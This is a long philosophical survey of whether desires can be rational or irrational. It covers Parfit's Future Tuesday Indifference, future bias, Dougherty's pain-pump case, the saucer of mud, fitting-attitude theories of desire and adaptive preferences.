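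Parfit also distinguishes what a person has reason to want from what it is rational for him to want. If someone falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. But when a person knows the relevant facts, what he has reason to want and what it is rational for him to want are the same. Hubin suggested that a desire for something undesirable might be mistaken without being irrational, like a false belief held on good evidence. This does not apply to the man who is indifferent to future Tuesdays, because he knows what the agony will be like.

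*Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring* (Shemmer 2020) discusses an argument against desire-based theories of reasons from Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Parfit argued that everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony. But someone might not care now about his future agony, even if he knew all the facts and thought clearly. If reasons came only from present desires, he would have no reason now to avoid it. Parfit concluded that not all reasons come from present desires. Anyone who wants to keep a desire-based theory must either find a source for this person's reason or deny that he has one.

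### Street's defence

Sharon Street denies in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational. Richard Chappell explains in his reply, the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), that she distinguishes two ways of imagining a man who has this indifference.

He might be indifferent to Tuesday pain only while it is still in the future. If so, his preferences change at midnight, and he regrets having booked the operation. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. On Monday he may try to make sure he cannot cancel, and on Tuesday he will try to undo whatever he arranged. Chappell compares this to a new person taking over the man's body once a week. On this view, his Monday self resembles a selfish person who escapes a small pain by making someone else suffer a large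 one. That may be wrong, but many philosophers would not call it irrational.

His indifference leads to some odd behaviour. If the hospital lets him postpone the operation, he will put it off each Tuesday until the following Tuesday, and will never have it. If Wednesday is the only other slot, he may pay on Monday to move the operation to Tuesday and pay again on Tuesday to move it back. But this behaviour doesn't show that his indifference is irrational, just as Ruth's two payments for swapping coffee and tea didn't show that her change of taste was irrational.

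Street's other version of the man, called Indy, is also indifferent to pain on Tuesdays themselves. Every Tuesday, perhaps because of some quirk of evolution, pain stops bothering him. He still has the sensation but stays calm, much as a Buddhist monk might while walking on hot coals. Indy seems quite sensible to schedule painful operations for Tuesdays, when he will not suffer from them, just as other people schedule them for when an anaesthetist is available.

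Street thinks that a person's reasons depend on what she values, so someone with coherent but very strange values has correspondingly strange reasons. Such people may look plainly irrational in a one-line description, but she argues that they seem less so when we imagine their lives in detail. The example of Indy supports this claim well, but he differs from the man in *Reasons and Persons*, who cares about his pain in the normal way throughout every Tuesday. To defend that man, Street has to rely on a conflict between his earlier and later selves, but Parfit stipulates that he regards the person who will suffer on Tuesday as fully himself.

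### Chappell's third version

Chappell argues that neither of Street's versions isolates the preference we want to judge. If the man's preferences change at midnight, we may be reacting to the conflict between his selves. And if pain feels different to Indy on Tuesdays, he may only be avoiding suffering, like everyone else. As a test, Chappell imagines Indy locked in a dungeon without a clock or calendar. He could work out that it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain, so his indifference cannot depend on what day he thinks it is.

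In Chappell's own version, the man's psychology is the same every day, and he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays simply because they are Tuesdays. If he mistakenly believes it is Wednesday, pain feels as agonizing as ever. Chappell then offers him a choice between two sessions on a machine that can produce any experience.

- On Tuesday, the machine gives him intense suffering. If necessary, it makes him believe that it is Wednesday, so that he cannot detach himself from the pain.
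- On Wednesday, the machine gives him moderate suffering.

If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he is sane, but he was never truly indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays, because someone who was would choose the intense suffering. If he chooses the intense suffering, Chappell says he seemed reasonable only because we assumed that he would not suffer. Either way, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* concludes that the preference itself seems as irrational as before.

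This is a good reply to anyone who was persuaded by Indy's calm. It does not refute Street's general view, because she can say that a man who knowingly chooses the machine on Tuesday is coherent and has no reason to choose otherwise. She might add that when he screams for the machine to stop, he is wrong about the date and would not endorse his plea if he knew what day it was. But that sounds like a poor reason to ignore the plea, since people in agony want it to stop because of how it feels, whatever the date.

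### Relief that a pain is over

The man's attitude looks less exceptional beside what philosophers call future bias, which most people share. Parfit asks us to imagine waking up in hospital with no memory of the previous day. A nurse says we either had a ten-hour operation yesterday, without anaesthetic, or will have a one-hour operation later today. The hospital gives patients a drug afterwards that makes them forget the pain. Most people would hope they had already had the ten-hour operation, even though this would mean far more pain in their lives.

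The loss of memory makes the comparison fair, since we can imagine a past pain and a future pain equally well but can remember only the past one. But the preference does not depend on losing the memory. In another version, the patient remembers being in pain yesterday but not for how long. Either it lasted five hours and is over, or it lasted two hours and there is another hour to come. Parfit would prefer the five hours. A person with this preference must count an hour of past pain as less than a third as bad as an hour of future pain, compared with less than a tenth as bad in the first version.

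Parfit argues that people's inability to do anything about past pain does not explain why they care less about it, since they can also do nothing about some future pain. A prisoner who knows that his captors will torture him this afternoon does not feel as though the torture were already over. *What Time-travel Teaches Us About Future-Bias* rejects the suggestion that the structure of time makes it permissible to care less about past pain. Someone about to travel back 300 years for a painful operation would presumably dread it, although the operation took place long before she was born.

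If future bias is rational, a difference in timing can justify preferring more pain to less. We then cannot condemn the man who ignores future Tuesdays merely on the grounds that pain hurts as much on any day, because past pain hurt as much too. Parfit notes that the same argument would count against self-interest, since other people's pain hurts them just as much. A critic has to explain why it matters whether a pain is over but not whether it falls on a Tuesday. The difference seems obvious to most people, but it is hard to state a principle that yields both verdicts without just listing them.

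### Dougherty's case against future bias

The difficulty disappears if future bias is irrational too. Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argues that future bias can lead a person to choose more pain without gaining anything in return. In the paper's example, a patient learns on Monday that she is equally likely to have either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday. The late course involves three hours on Thursday. On Wednesday, she will not remember whether she had an operation on Tuesday.

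Dougherty also assumes that she is averse to risk and will accept slightly more pain on average to narrow the gap between the better and worse outcomes. On Monday, the early course is the worse outcome. A doctor offers her a pill that would shorten Thursday's pain by 29 minutes if she is on the early course and lengthen it by 31 minutes if she is on the late one. She takes it because it halves the gap between the outcomes and adds only a minute to the average pain.

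By Wednesday, any pain on Tuesday is in the past and no longer troubles her much, so the late course is now the worse outcome. The doctor offers another pill, which would lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes on the late one. This again narrows the gap between the outcomes without adding pain on average, so she takes it too.

| | Total pain on the early course | Total pain on the late course |
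|---|---|---|
| No pills | 5 hours | 3 hours |
| Monday's pill only | 4 hours 31 minutes | 3 hours 31 minutes |
| Both pills | 5 hours 1 minute | 3 hours 1 minute |

Whichever course she is on, she suffers an extra minute of pain and gains nothing. Dougherty calls her a "pain pump" and says that she would take both pills even if she knew about the whole series from the start. *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps?* agrees that it is irrational to combine future bias with strong aversion to risk. But the extra minute does not show which of the two is irrational. Dougherty presents the case as a puzzle because each seems permissible. A moderate Humean could say that only the combination is irrational.

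*Future-Bias and Practical Reason* (Dougherty, 2015) drops the assumption about risk. Its example is Victoria, who counts five hours of past pleasure or pain as equal to one hour in the future. She eats at a restaurant that asks customers to pay whatever the meal is worth to them. Before dinner, she values each minute of pleasure at $1 and expects 50 minutes, so she plans to pay $50. After dinner, the 50 minutes are worth only 10 future minutes to her, so she leaves $10. Another time, she decides that her fair share of clearing rubbish from a riverbank is five unpleasant hours. When she has finished, the five hours seem to her like a sacrifice of only one, so she goes back to work.

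Dougherty thinks that a person should put the same price on an experience before and after she has it. If she is indifferent between $1 and a minute of future pleasure, she should also be indifferent between $1 and a minute of pleasure she has just had. Transitivity then requires her to be indifferent between the past minute and the future one, which rules out future bias.

A defender of future bias will deny that the price must stay the same, since a person who prefers future pleasure would pay more for it. Dougherty accepts that it can be reasonable to trust the intuition about the operations more than his premises. He claims only that the argument should make people less confident that the bias is rational. The argument does show that few people follow their future bias consistently, because hardly anyone thinks a good dinner becomes a waste of money as soon as it is over. But people may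 only be judging whether their earlier decision was sensible, which is compatible with wanting pleasures to be still to come.

### Whether future bias is open to rational assessment

In *Why Future-Bias Isn't Rationally Evaluable*, Phillips (2021) argues that future-biased preferences are neither rational nor irrational, so both sides of this debate are wrong. Suppose a magician offers you either a wonderful holiday in your past or a merely pleasant one in your future. Phillips argues roughly as follows.

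1. A preference is open to rational assessment only if the person could adequately imagine both options and compare their value to her on that basis.
2. To judge how pleasant the past holiday was, she must imagine it from the inside, as happening now.
3. To have a future-biased preference, she must also imagine it as past.
4. She cannot coherently imagine the same experience as both present and past.
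5. So a future-biased preference is not open to rational assessment.

A person can learn how enjoyable a holiday would be by imagining it as present, and then take into account her separate belief that it is over. Phillips argues that it does not help to imagine the holiday first and then imagine looking back on it, because this just switches between a picture in which the holiday is not past and one that contains only a memory of it. But it is not clear why a single picture has to show both how enjoyable the holiday would be and that it is over.

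The argument may also apply too widely. To judge how bad next Tuesday's agony will be, the man has to imagine it as happening now. Phillips thinks that the same considerations ultimately apply to future experiences, and that a preference for nearer pleasures, defined in a similar way, would probably not be open to assessment either. For that bias, Phillips suggests assessing what people do. We could likewise criticize the man for booking the Tuesday operation, but most people think something is wrong with him even if he never gets the chance to book one.

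### What surveys have found

Surveys confirm that future bias is common but suggest that it has limits. According to Phillips, studies by Preston Greene and colleagues found that people tended to prefer ten bad experiences in the past to one in the future. But when offered ten favourite meals in the past or one in the future, most did not choose the future meal. This is evidence that people give past pleasures some weight.

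Wheeler found in a dissertation that people prefer pain to be past both for themselves and for others, and will accept more past pain to avoid future pain. Greene et al. (2021) likewise found no difference between preferences about one's own life and someone else's. The philosopher David Brink had argued that it is arbitrary to be future-biased about oneself but not about people who are far away. If people have similar attitudes toward themselves and others, the factual premise of his argument is false.

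*Future bias in action* has the largest sample, with 1,462 people. Participants showed significantly less future bias when they considered scenarios in which they could affect their own past experiences. So people may show future bias partly because they normally cannot change the past, though Parfit's prisoner example shows that this does not completely justify the bias. None of these surveys included questions about Tuesdays, and a survey of what people prefer cannot by itself establish what they ought to prefer.

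### How much depends on intuition

Chappell says that his verdict is intuitive, and Parfit's argument also eventually relies on asking us to see that "because it is Tuesday" is no reason. This weakens their case less than it may seem to, because some criticisms of belief also rest on intuitions about what counts as a reason. Suppose a man has seen fire burn people on every day of the week but is nearly certain that it will not burn anyone on future Tuesdays. Probabilism and conditionalization permit this, so we can criticize him only by saying that the day of the week is no reason to expect fire to behave differently.

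When the believer puts his hand in the fire on Tuesday, he learns that he was wrong, but the man in the operating theatre learns nothing, because he already knew how much it would hurt and how much he would mind. On Tuesday he condemns the choice he made on Monday, but on Monday he expected that and did not care. The case for calling him irrational therefore has to depend more on intuition.

It is also unclear what the intuition is about. It is strong when we imagine the man screaming on Tuesday and much weaker when we imagine Indy lying there calmly, although both prefer the Tuesday operation and both satisfy the axioms. Few would object if Indy preferred level 9 pains that he would not mind to level 2 pains that he would. People seem to be troubled that someone will suffer and want it to stop, and that the person choosing gives this no weight, rather than by the mention of Tuesday as such.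 Parfit can explain that reaction by saying that agony is bad in itself, but the reaction also fits a theory on which agony matters because the sufferer desperately wants it to end.

### How a subjectivist can account for future pain

Subjectivists, who think that reasons come from what people desire or care about, disagree about which desires count. Shemmer describes a young mountaineer who climbs without a rope and says he doesn't care at all if he ends up in a wheelchair. If only present desires are a basic source of reasons, as Street thinks, his future pain gives him no reason to be careful. This implies that a person who truly did not care about future pain would be making no mistake, which is less alarming in practice than it sounds because nearly everyone does care.

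David Sobel proposed in 2011 that future desires, as well as present ones, give a person reasons now. On his view, part of being in agony is disliking it, and this dislike is a kind of desire, so anyone in agony has a reason to stop it. He adds that if a person will have a reason to get something later, she has a reason now to help bring it about. The dislike the man would feel on Tuesday therefore gives him a reason on Monday to choose the pain on Wednesday instead.

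Sobel's principle gives a plausible answer for each of the three versions of the man. The man whose concern returns at midnight has a reason to avoid the Tuesday operation, because he will hate it. The man in Chappell's experiment has a reason to avoid the machine on Tuesday, because he will be desperate to get off it. Indy has no such reason, because he will not mind. These answers do not require the assumption that anything is worth wanting independently of what people want.

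Shemmer objects that the principle also gives weight to desires that seem irrelevant now. Suppose a scholar knows that she will one day lose all her intellectual interests and care only about getting rich. It seems implausible that she must start working towards her future fortune today. Sobel defends the principle partly by saying that a person is the same person over time, so her future concerns are hers. Shemmer replies that a birthday ten years from now will also be hers, but she need not celebrate it today. Her past concerns were hers as well, and nobody thinks she must act on all of those.

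Sobel could limit the principle to desires about what is happening at the time, such as wanting a present pain to stop. That would exclude the scholar's future wish to be rich one day. Shemmer considers this limit ad hoc, and it would also exclude ordinary desires such as wanting to go dancing tonight. The natural reason to single out pain is that it matters in a way that other objects of desire may not, but a subjectivist who said so would be close to agreeing with Parfit.

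Shemmer proposes that future reasons sometimes count in the present, and count more for some people than for others. People are often wrong about what they care about. The mountaineer may sincerely say that he doesn't mind what happens to him later when he does. So a person can have good reason, given her real concerns, to adopt a stable policy of taking her future seriously and to keep to it even when she feels indifferent. This is a sensible account of why real people should look after themselves, but it does not explain why a man should do so if, by stipulation, he really is indifferent and knows it.

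Sobel's principle does apply to him, but it would hardly count against the choice of the woman who prefers ruin to a scratch on her finger. She will presumably dislike being poor and friendless, which gives her some reason now to avoid it. But if, unlike the man on the operating table, she never changes her mind about which is worse, her future desires support the choice she makes today.

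## Wanting a saucer of mud and the idea that desires can be correct or incorrect

The woman who prefers ruin to a scratch on her finger will never regret her choice, so a critic can't fault it by appealing to what she will want later. The critic might instead say that she is wrong about what is worth wanting. On this view, a desire is correct or incorrect depending on its object, much as a belief is true or false depending on the facts. Philosophers who defend such views often begin with two strange cases, one about a saucer of mud and one about a man who turns on radios.

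### The mud and the radios

In *Intention* (1957), Anscombe imagines someone who says he wants a saucer of mud. When people ask what for, he says he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. Anscombe thought that a listener who did not dismiss him as "a dull babbling loon" would try to find out what he saw in the mud. It might be a symbol of something, or he might like to have something to call his own. If he rejects every suggestion of this kind, it becomes hard to understand what he means by saying he wants it.

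The case supports the old thesis that people desire things only "under the guise of the good", meaning that anyone who wants something sees some good in it. The thesis allows people to want bad things. For example, a burglar may want a stranger's jewellery because it is beautiful. Anscombe compared the link between wanting and goodness to the link between judgement and truth, which doesn't prevent people from making false judgements.

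Anscombe doubted that the man had described an intelligible desire at all, rather than accusing him of having an irrational one. The case therefore matters to the criticism of desires only indirectly. If wanting a thing always involves seeing it as good, then anyone who wants something can be wrong about whether it is good.

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he does not want to hear anything. Quinn was arguing against the theory that a desire is only a disposition to act. According to that theory, the man wants radios to be on, because he does whatever he thinks will turn them on. But Quinn thought that the disposition alone did nothing to justify turning on a radio.

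Graham Oddie develops the example in a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017). A demon has put a chip in the man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach. He dislikes the noise and would be just as happy if radios didn't exist, but he can't stop, any more than a shy person can stop blushing. A woman has the same disposition, but she is drawn to the idea of the radio being on and feels satisfied when she hears it. Oddie concludes that only the woman wants the radios to be on, because only she sees anything good in it.

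That conclusion may go too far. The two people differ in their feelings as well as in what seems good to them. A Humean could say that a desire involves dispositions to act and to feel pleasure, longing and disappointment, and that the man lacks a desire because he has none of these feelings.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in the same collection, also deny that the man's seeing no good in turning on radios is what makes his behaviour puzzling. If he believed that turning on radios was good in itself, his behaviour would be no easier to understand, since we would also have a baffling belief to explain. In their introduction, Lauria and Deonna reply that an action can be odd and still be justified from the agent's point of view. If a woman saw turning on radios as good, it might be irrational for her not to do it, however strange we found her.

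Döring and Eker are right that just adding the word "good" doesn't help much, but Anscombe's listener was asking for something more specific. McCormack (2023), in *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, suggests that the man might find the smooth motion of the dial pleasantly satisfying, which would let us understand him. But this doesn't favour the guise of the good, because a Humean can also understand him by saying that people tend to want what they enjoy, without adding that enjoyment is good. The two cases show that an intelligible desire involves more than behaviour, but not that it involves a view about goodness.

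### Three accounts of what makes a desire correct

Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher, held that a thing is good when it is correct to love it, just as a thing is true when it is correct to affirm it. Many later philosophers have similarly held that a thing is good if and only if it is fitting to desire it, as a person is admirable if and only if it is fitting to admire her. A desire is fitting when its object merits desire.

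Oddie explains this by saying that to desire something is for it to seem good. Something can seem good to someone who doesn't believe it is good, just as a white rose can look pink through tinted glasses to someone who knows it is white. One of Oddie's arguments is that we need some evidence about what is good. Formal rules such as transitivity can't provide it, since they are compatible with nothing being better than anything else. If desires are appearances of goodness, they can provide it, as sight provides evidence about colour. Oddie admits that this argument is not decisive, because emotions might provide the evidence instead.

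If desires are appearances, they can be illusions. Suppose the woman learned that the demon had given her the desire for radios to be on. She would have no more reason to trust it than to trust an optical illusion after measuring the lines. Hubin would disagree, because he holds that any basic desire that can be satisfied counts in favour of acting on it.

Gregory defends a bolder view in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?* (2017). He argues that to desire to do something just is to believe that one has a normative reason to do it, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of doing it. For example, wanting to read a novel might just be believing that there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it would be fun. The desire is stronger when the person takes the reason to be stronger.

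This view gives desires the same standard as beliefs. A desire for mud is mistaken if there is no reason to get any mud, and irrational if the person's evidence shows that there is none. Gregory also uses the view to answer the Humean argument from direction of fit, arguing that one state of mind can have both directions of fit as long as they concern different propositions. The desire to read the novel should match the facts about whether there is a reason to read it, and it is satisfied when the person reads the novel, which makes the world match the desire.

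Federico Lauria proposes that to desire something is to represent it as what ought to be. He thinks this explains why desire comes between evaluation and action. People want cancer to stop killing people because that would be good, and they are motivated to help because they want it. Olivier Massin defends a similar view by comparing desire and aversion with obligation and prohibition. If an act is obligatory, not doing it is forbidden. Likewise, if someone wants to wear a hat, she is averse to not wearing one. Goodness and badness are not related in this way, because wearing a hat might be good, say because it is elegant, even if going without one would not be bad.

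| Account | To want some mud is | The desire is correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Goodness | for having mud to seem good | having mud is good |
| Reasons | to believe that there is a reason to get mud | there is a reason to get it |
| Ought | to represent having mud as what ought to be | it ought to be that one has mud |

The accounts give different results when two good things exclude each other. Suppose a woman wants to spend her one free evening at a concert and also wants to spend it with her sister. Both would be good, and she has a reason to do each, so on the first two accounts both desires can be correct. But it can't be true that she ought, all things considered, to do both. Lauria's account therefore has to use a weaker sense of "ought", in which one requirement can outweigh another, or else count one of two sensible desires as mistaken. Massin's argument has a related problem. Someone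 can want to wear a hat in one respect without being in any respect averse to going without one, so the argument works better for what people want on balance.

On all three accounts, an intrinsic desire can be mistaken, which Hume denied. None of them specifies what is good, what reasons there are or what ought to be, so a critic who uses them still needs an argument that mud is not worth having.

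### Standards that do not mention goodness

In *Desire's Own Reasons*, Uku Tooming looks for a standard closer to how desires work. He asks what could be a reason for an intrinsic desire in the way that evidence is a reason for a belief. Such a reason must be able to affect the desire directly, and the person must be able to see that it makes the desire appropriate.

Tooming accepts that a desire may be correct, in one sense, when the person gets what she wants. But he thinks this standard can't supply reasons for the desire, because the fact that she will get something doesn't indicate whether she should want it. He thinks goodness in general can't supply reasons either, because countless good things have nothing to do with a particular person, and ordinary people's desires don't reliably respond to them.

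In his own proposal, Tooming distinguishes satisfying a desire from satisfying the person who has it. Someone who wants an ice cream and gets exactly that ice cream has satisfied her desire, but she may still be disappointed. Tooming argues that a desire is correct if its object would satisfy the person, and that the reasons for the desire are the facts that explain why the object would satisfy her. For instance, the dill in a mushroom soup is a reason to want the soup if it helps explain why eating the soup would be satisfying.

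In support, he points out that people want a thing less if it keeps disappointing them and more if it turns out better than they expected. Imagination can have the same effect. Studies of food cravings have found that imagining a food strengthens the craving if the food seems appealing and weakens it if not.

By this standard, the man who wants mud makes a mistake if getting it wouldn't satisfy him. The woman who prefers ruin to a scratch may make none, because she might be deeply satisfied with her unscratched finger even when she is ruined. A Humean could accept that result. But some sensible desires have no reasons of Tooming's kind. Someone who wants to be remembered after her death can't be satisfied when it happens, and she can't coherently imagine being alive to enjoy it. Tooming accepts this and says there may be reasons of another kind for such desires.

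We also probably cannot find the standard for an attitude by looking at what it responds to. People's beliefs often respond to what would be comforting, but comfort does not make a belief correct. Tooming would call this a malfunction, as when someone goes on wanting what always disappoints her. But to tell malfunctions from normal cases, we already need some idea of what the attitude is supposed to do.

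Verdejo defends norms that concern only how desires fit together. His example is Theresa, an expert on politics who wants Britain to leave the European Union and also wants it to remain. She has convincing reasons on both sides, but her friends stop taking her seriously. Verdejo thinks they are right, because a person who grasps what she wants has to respect simple logical relations between the things she wants. Someone who wants a wall to be green, for instance, should accept that she wants it to be some colour.

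This principle does not seem to hold generally. A patient may want a painless extraction without wanting an extraction, even though the first is impossible without the second. Theresa's friends may also be objecting to her indecision, since there is nothing wrong with seeing attractions in both outcomes. In any case, norms of this kind are structural, so the man who wants a saucer of mud can satisfy them by also wanting a saucer of something.

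### The demon who wants you to want mud

Suppose a demon threatens to torture everyone on Earth unless you want a saucer of mud for its own sake. You now have an excellent reason to want it, but the mud is no better than before. If "good" meant "what a person ought to desire", the demon could make mud good just by threatening people.

Suppose someone threatens to harm you unless you want a saucer of mud. The threat makes the desire useful to have, but it doesn't show that the mud is worth having. If a hypnotist could give you the desire, you would be right to visit one, even though the desire would be incorrect. Philosophers call the problem of distinguishing reasons that make a desire useful from reasons that make it correct the wrong-kind-of-reason problem.

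The same problem arises for belief. The demon might instead threaten to torture everyone unless you believe that the saucer is full of gold. You would have an excellent reason to get yourself to believe it, but no evidence that it was true. Nobody concludes from this that beliefs have no standard of correctness, so the original threat doesn't show that desires have none. Most people can't believe something just because a reward depends on it, and similarly, a threat is more likely to make you want to want the mud than to make you want it.

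But we can explain why the belief about the gold is incorrect without mentioning reasons for belief, by saying that there is no gold. To explain why the desire is incorrect, we have to say that mud isn't good. Someone who defines goodness in terms of fitting desire can't use that explanation, because she needs to know which desires are fitting before she can say what is good.

One response, which Oddie attributes to A. C. Ewing and Jonas Olson, is to distinguish two senses of "ought". You ought to want the mud in the moral sense, but not in the sense of fittingness. This gives the right verdict but doesn't explain what the second sense is. Oddie instead proposes that an attitude is fitting when it represents its object accurately. If wanting the mud involves the mud seeming good, the desire is inaccurate whatever the demon does. This explanation uses the idea of goodness, so it can't also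 define goodness. Oddie accepts that because he wants to defend the link between goodness and fitting desire, not reduce one to the other.

Krister Bykvist raises another difficulty for the link. A world that contains happy egrets might be good even if nobody capable of favouring anything ever exists in it. But if the fitting response to goodness were delight, nobody anywhere could coherently respond that way to such a world. People can delight only in what they believe is the case, and no one who is delighted can coherently believe that nobody capable of favouring anything ever exists. Oddie replies that we can want there to have been such a world without believing that there is one, so desire is a better candidate than delight for the fitting response.

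### Wanting what one believes is worthless

A woman has been seeing someone who disappears for days, sends ambiguous messages and manipulates her. She judges that nothing about spending time with him is good, even in a small way. But she badly wants to see him, and she keeps checking her phone, hoping to hear from him. In *A Puzzle for Evaluation Theories of Desire*, Grzankowski uses a case like this to argue against the views that desires are appearances of goodness and that they are beliefs about it.

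If her desire is an appearance, she shouldn't count as irrational, just as people who know a stick is straight aren't irrational when it looks bent in water. But most people would say she is. If her desire is a belief, she believes both that seeing him would be good and that it would not, which makes her as confused as someone who says that grass is green and then that it isn't. Grzankowski says that Gregory's view has the same problem, since we can suppose that she believes she has no reason at all to see the man.

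In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer raises a similar objection but has a different view of what is rational. Suppose someone believes that nobody ever has a reason to do what is morally wrong. Out of envy, he is briefly tempted to sabotage a colleague's project, and the thought horrifies him. Under Gregory's theory, he holds contradictory beliefs and is therefore irrational. Archer thinks that being tempted is not irrational as long as the person doesn't give in.

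Gregory would probably question these descriptions. He discusses an addict who craves heroin but sees very little reason to take it, and suggests that she may have a weak desire that motivates her too much, or a compulsion that isn't a desire. The woman with the phone may likewise see some good in the man's company, such as the excitement. This is often true of real people, but it would be rash to insist that it's true of everyone who denies it. Calling every exception a compulsion also makes the theory hard to test.

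Grzankowski's own solution is that the woman's desire and her judgement form a "misfit". A desire is fitting only if its object is good, and a belief is fitting only if it is true. If seeing the man would be good, her judgement is unfitting, and if it would not be good, her desire is unfitting. Either way, she has made a mistake. This explains why she seems worse off than someone looking at a bent stick, even though she doesn't contradict herself.

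The solution also helps with temptation. The envious man's desire is unfitting if his judgement is right, but he isn't necessarily to blame for it. Grzankowski also doesn't need the guise of the good, because he can say that desires are fitting when their objects are good even if some people want things that they neither believe to be good nor see as good. Fear of a harmless spider can be unfitting in the same way.

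That is an advantage, because there are many apparent exceptions to the guise of the good. Döring and Eker describe someone in a business meeting who suddenly wants to tell a joke that he knows is offensive and not even funny. Their other cases involve people who have no opinion about the value of what they want. Thomas wants to go to the kitchen to make coffee and has never considered whether going there would be good. Pauline wants to see a new French film but doesn't know whether it will be any good, so she suspends judgement about whether seeing it would be good.

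Pauline's case is the easiest to accommodate, because she may think the chance of a masterpiece counts in favour of going even though she doesn't know how the evening will turn out. Satan makes evil his good, but Anscombe said he could still explain what he liked about it, such as the freedom of refusing to submit. Gregory says that Satan believes he has reasons to do bad things. A sudden urge to tell a terrible joke is harder to accommodate, because the person who has it may have no such explanation.

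### Cats, infants and psychopaths

A cat can want milk, and a baby can want to be picked up, but it seems far-fetched to say that either has beliefs about normative reasons. Gregory offers two replies. The first is that animals have a very simple grasp of reasons. We say that a cat wants milk even though it doesn't know that milk comes from mammals, and it may similarly be able to see an action as favoured in some way without understanding much about reasons. The second is that animals have drives rather than desires in the strict sense. Gregory thinks the first reply may suit chimpanzees and the second may suit salmon.

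The second reply is hard to accept because it implies that a hungry baby has no desire for milk. This is less of a problem for Oddie's view, since things can seem a certain way to a creature that has no beliefs about them. It is even less of a problem for Grzankowski's solution, because a desire can be unfitting whether or not the creature knows anything about goodness, as when a dog wants to eat chocolate, which is bad for it.

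Archer also argues that a person can believe he has a reason without having the matching desire. In one example, a psychopath called Sam enjoys torturing small animals. On a philosophy course, he becomes completely convinced that he has a normative reason to stop, but he feels no pity or guilt and has no desire to stop. Gregory has replied to similar cases by distinguishing desire from motivation. For instance, a smoker who sees good reason to quit may want to quit but be unable to motivate herself. Archer points out that this distinction is not evidence that Sam wants to stop.

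Gregory gives a better answer in later work. As McCormack explains, Gregory there counts a belief about reasons as a desire only if it comes with the right kind of disposition to act. Sam's belief has no such disposition, so it isn't a desire. This also makes sense of a requirement Gregory proposes elsewhere, that people should desire to do what they believe they have a reason to do. If every belief about reasons were a desire, nobody could break that requirement. But Gregory now has to explain why the disposition, as well as the belief, should come and go with the evidence.

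### Whether evidence changes what people want

Gregory thinks desires respond to evidence too readily to be appearances. *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling in its trailer, but he heard from reviews and friends that it was terrible, and he did not much want to see it. *The King's Speech* looked extremely dull in its trailer, but he heard it was wonderful and made sacrifices to see it. He says that in both cases his desires followed his beliefs rather than the appearances.

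McCormack replies that desires respond to evidence much less reliably than beliefs do. Someone may want a third cup of coffee although she believes she won't enjoy it and will feel sick afterwards. We expect people to give up a belief as soon as they accept strong evidence against it, but we don't expect their desires to change so quickly. If desires were beliefs, it would be strange to expect so much less of them.

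McCormack also explains how appearances could respond to evidence indirectly. What a person sees in a thing depends on how she thinks of it. A visitor to a eucalypt forest may see the round-leaved saplings and the long-leaved trees as different species until a friend explains that they are the same species at different ages. Likewise, a vegan who wants some marshmallows may be repelled as soon as she learns that they contain gelatine. The information changes how she thinks of the marshmallows so that they no longer seem good, even though it isn't direct evidence that they are bad.

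Gregory's film example doesn't settle whether evidence can change intrinsic desires, because wanting to see a film is usually instrumental. He wanted an enjoyable evening and changed his mind about which film would provide it, as Jeffrey's rule would lead us to expect even if intrinsic desires never responded to evidence. A better test would be whether testimony could make someone stop wanting enjoyment itself, or start wanting mud for its own sake. It is hard to imagine such testimony. If a friend told us that mud is good for the skin, we would want it for our skin, so the desire would still be instrumental.

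Intrinsic desires could still have a standard of correctness despite that difficulty. A person could have an unfitting desire that no evidence would remove, just as she could have a phobia that no evidence would cure. But the difficulty does weaken the comparison with belief, because people can correct a false belief about rain by looking outside, and they have no equally simple way to find out that they want the wrong things.

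### How strongly a thing deserves to be wanted

The woman who prefers ruin to a scratch makes no mistake under a standard that covers only whether a thing is good. A scratch hurts, so avoiding one is good and she has a reason to do it, which makes her desire to protect her finger fitting. Her preference also passes Fink's test for comparative desires, since ruin is better than a scratch in one respect, that it leaves her finger unharmed. If she has made a mistake, it must be about how much the finger matters compared with everything else.

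A desire might be fitting when its strength matches how good its object is. Oddie allows for this by letting favouring, like goodness, come in degrees. But suppose two mothers each have a child in the same hospital ward with the same illness. The two recoveries would be equally good. If fitting strength depended only on goodness, each mother should want the other child's recovery as much as her own child's, and most people would think something was wrong with a mother who did.

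We could also let the fitting strength of a desire depend on a person's relationships. But people can properly care about different things even without such relationships. One man may devote his life to moths and another to chess, and neither is mistaken about the value of the other's interest. Each man's own interest matters more to him because he cares about it, and a Humean will say that things always come to matter in this way.

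Credences don't raise this problem, because the truth about the weather is the same for the moth collector and the chess player, but their desires seem to have no such common target.

A defender of fitting desire can answer that each person's desires have a range of acceptable strengths rather than a single correct one. Such a range could allow for both mothers and both hobbies and still exclude the preference for ruin. We can say that someone should care more about her friends than about a scratch without knowing exactly how much she should care about them.

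This seems the right answer for anyone who already believes that some things are worth wanting. It won't persuade a Humean, who will say that ruin is worse than a scratch for most people because they want to keep their homes and friends, and that this woman does not. To show that her preference is mistaken, the critic has to argue that friends are worth having even for someone who does not care about them.

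## The fox and the grapes, and judging a desire by how it was formed

We might be able to criticize how a person came to want something even if we can't show that she is wrong to want it. People often criticize beliefs for how they were formed. If a man believes his business is safe only because he couldn't bear to lose it, we distrust his belief before we have seen the accounts. Some philosophers have proposed similar tests for desires, based on where a desire came from or how new information would affect it.

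The usual example is Aesop's fable of the fox who finds that he can't reach some grapes, declares that they are sour and no longer wants them. The social theorist Jon Elster used the fox in *Sour Grapes* (1983) as the model of what philosophers now call an adaptive preference. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) defines adaptive preference formation as unconsciously altering one's preferences in light of the available options.

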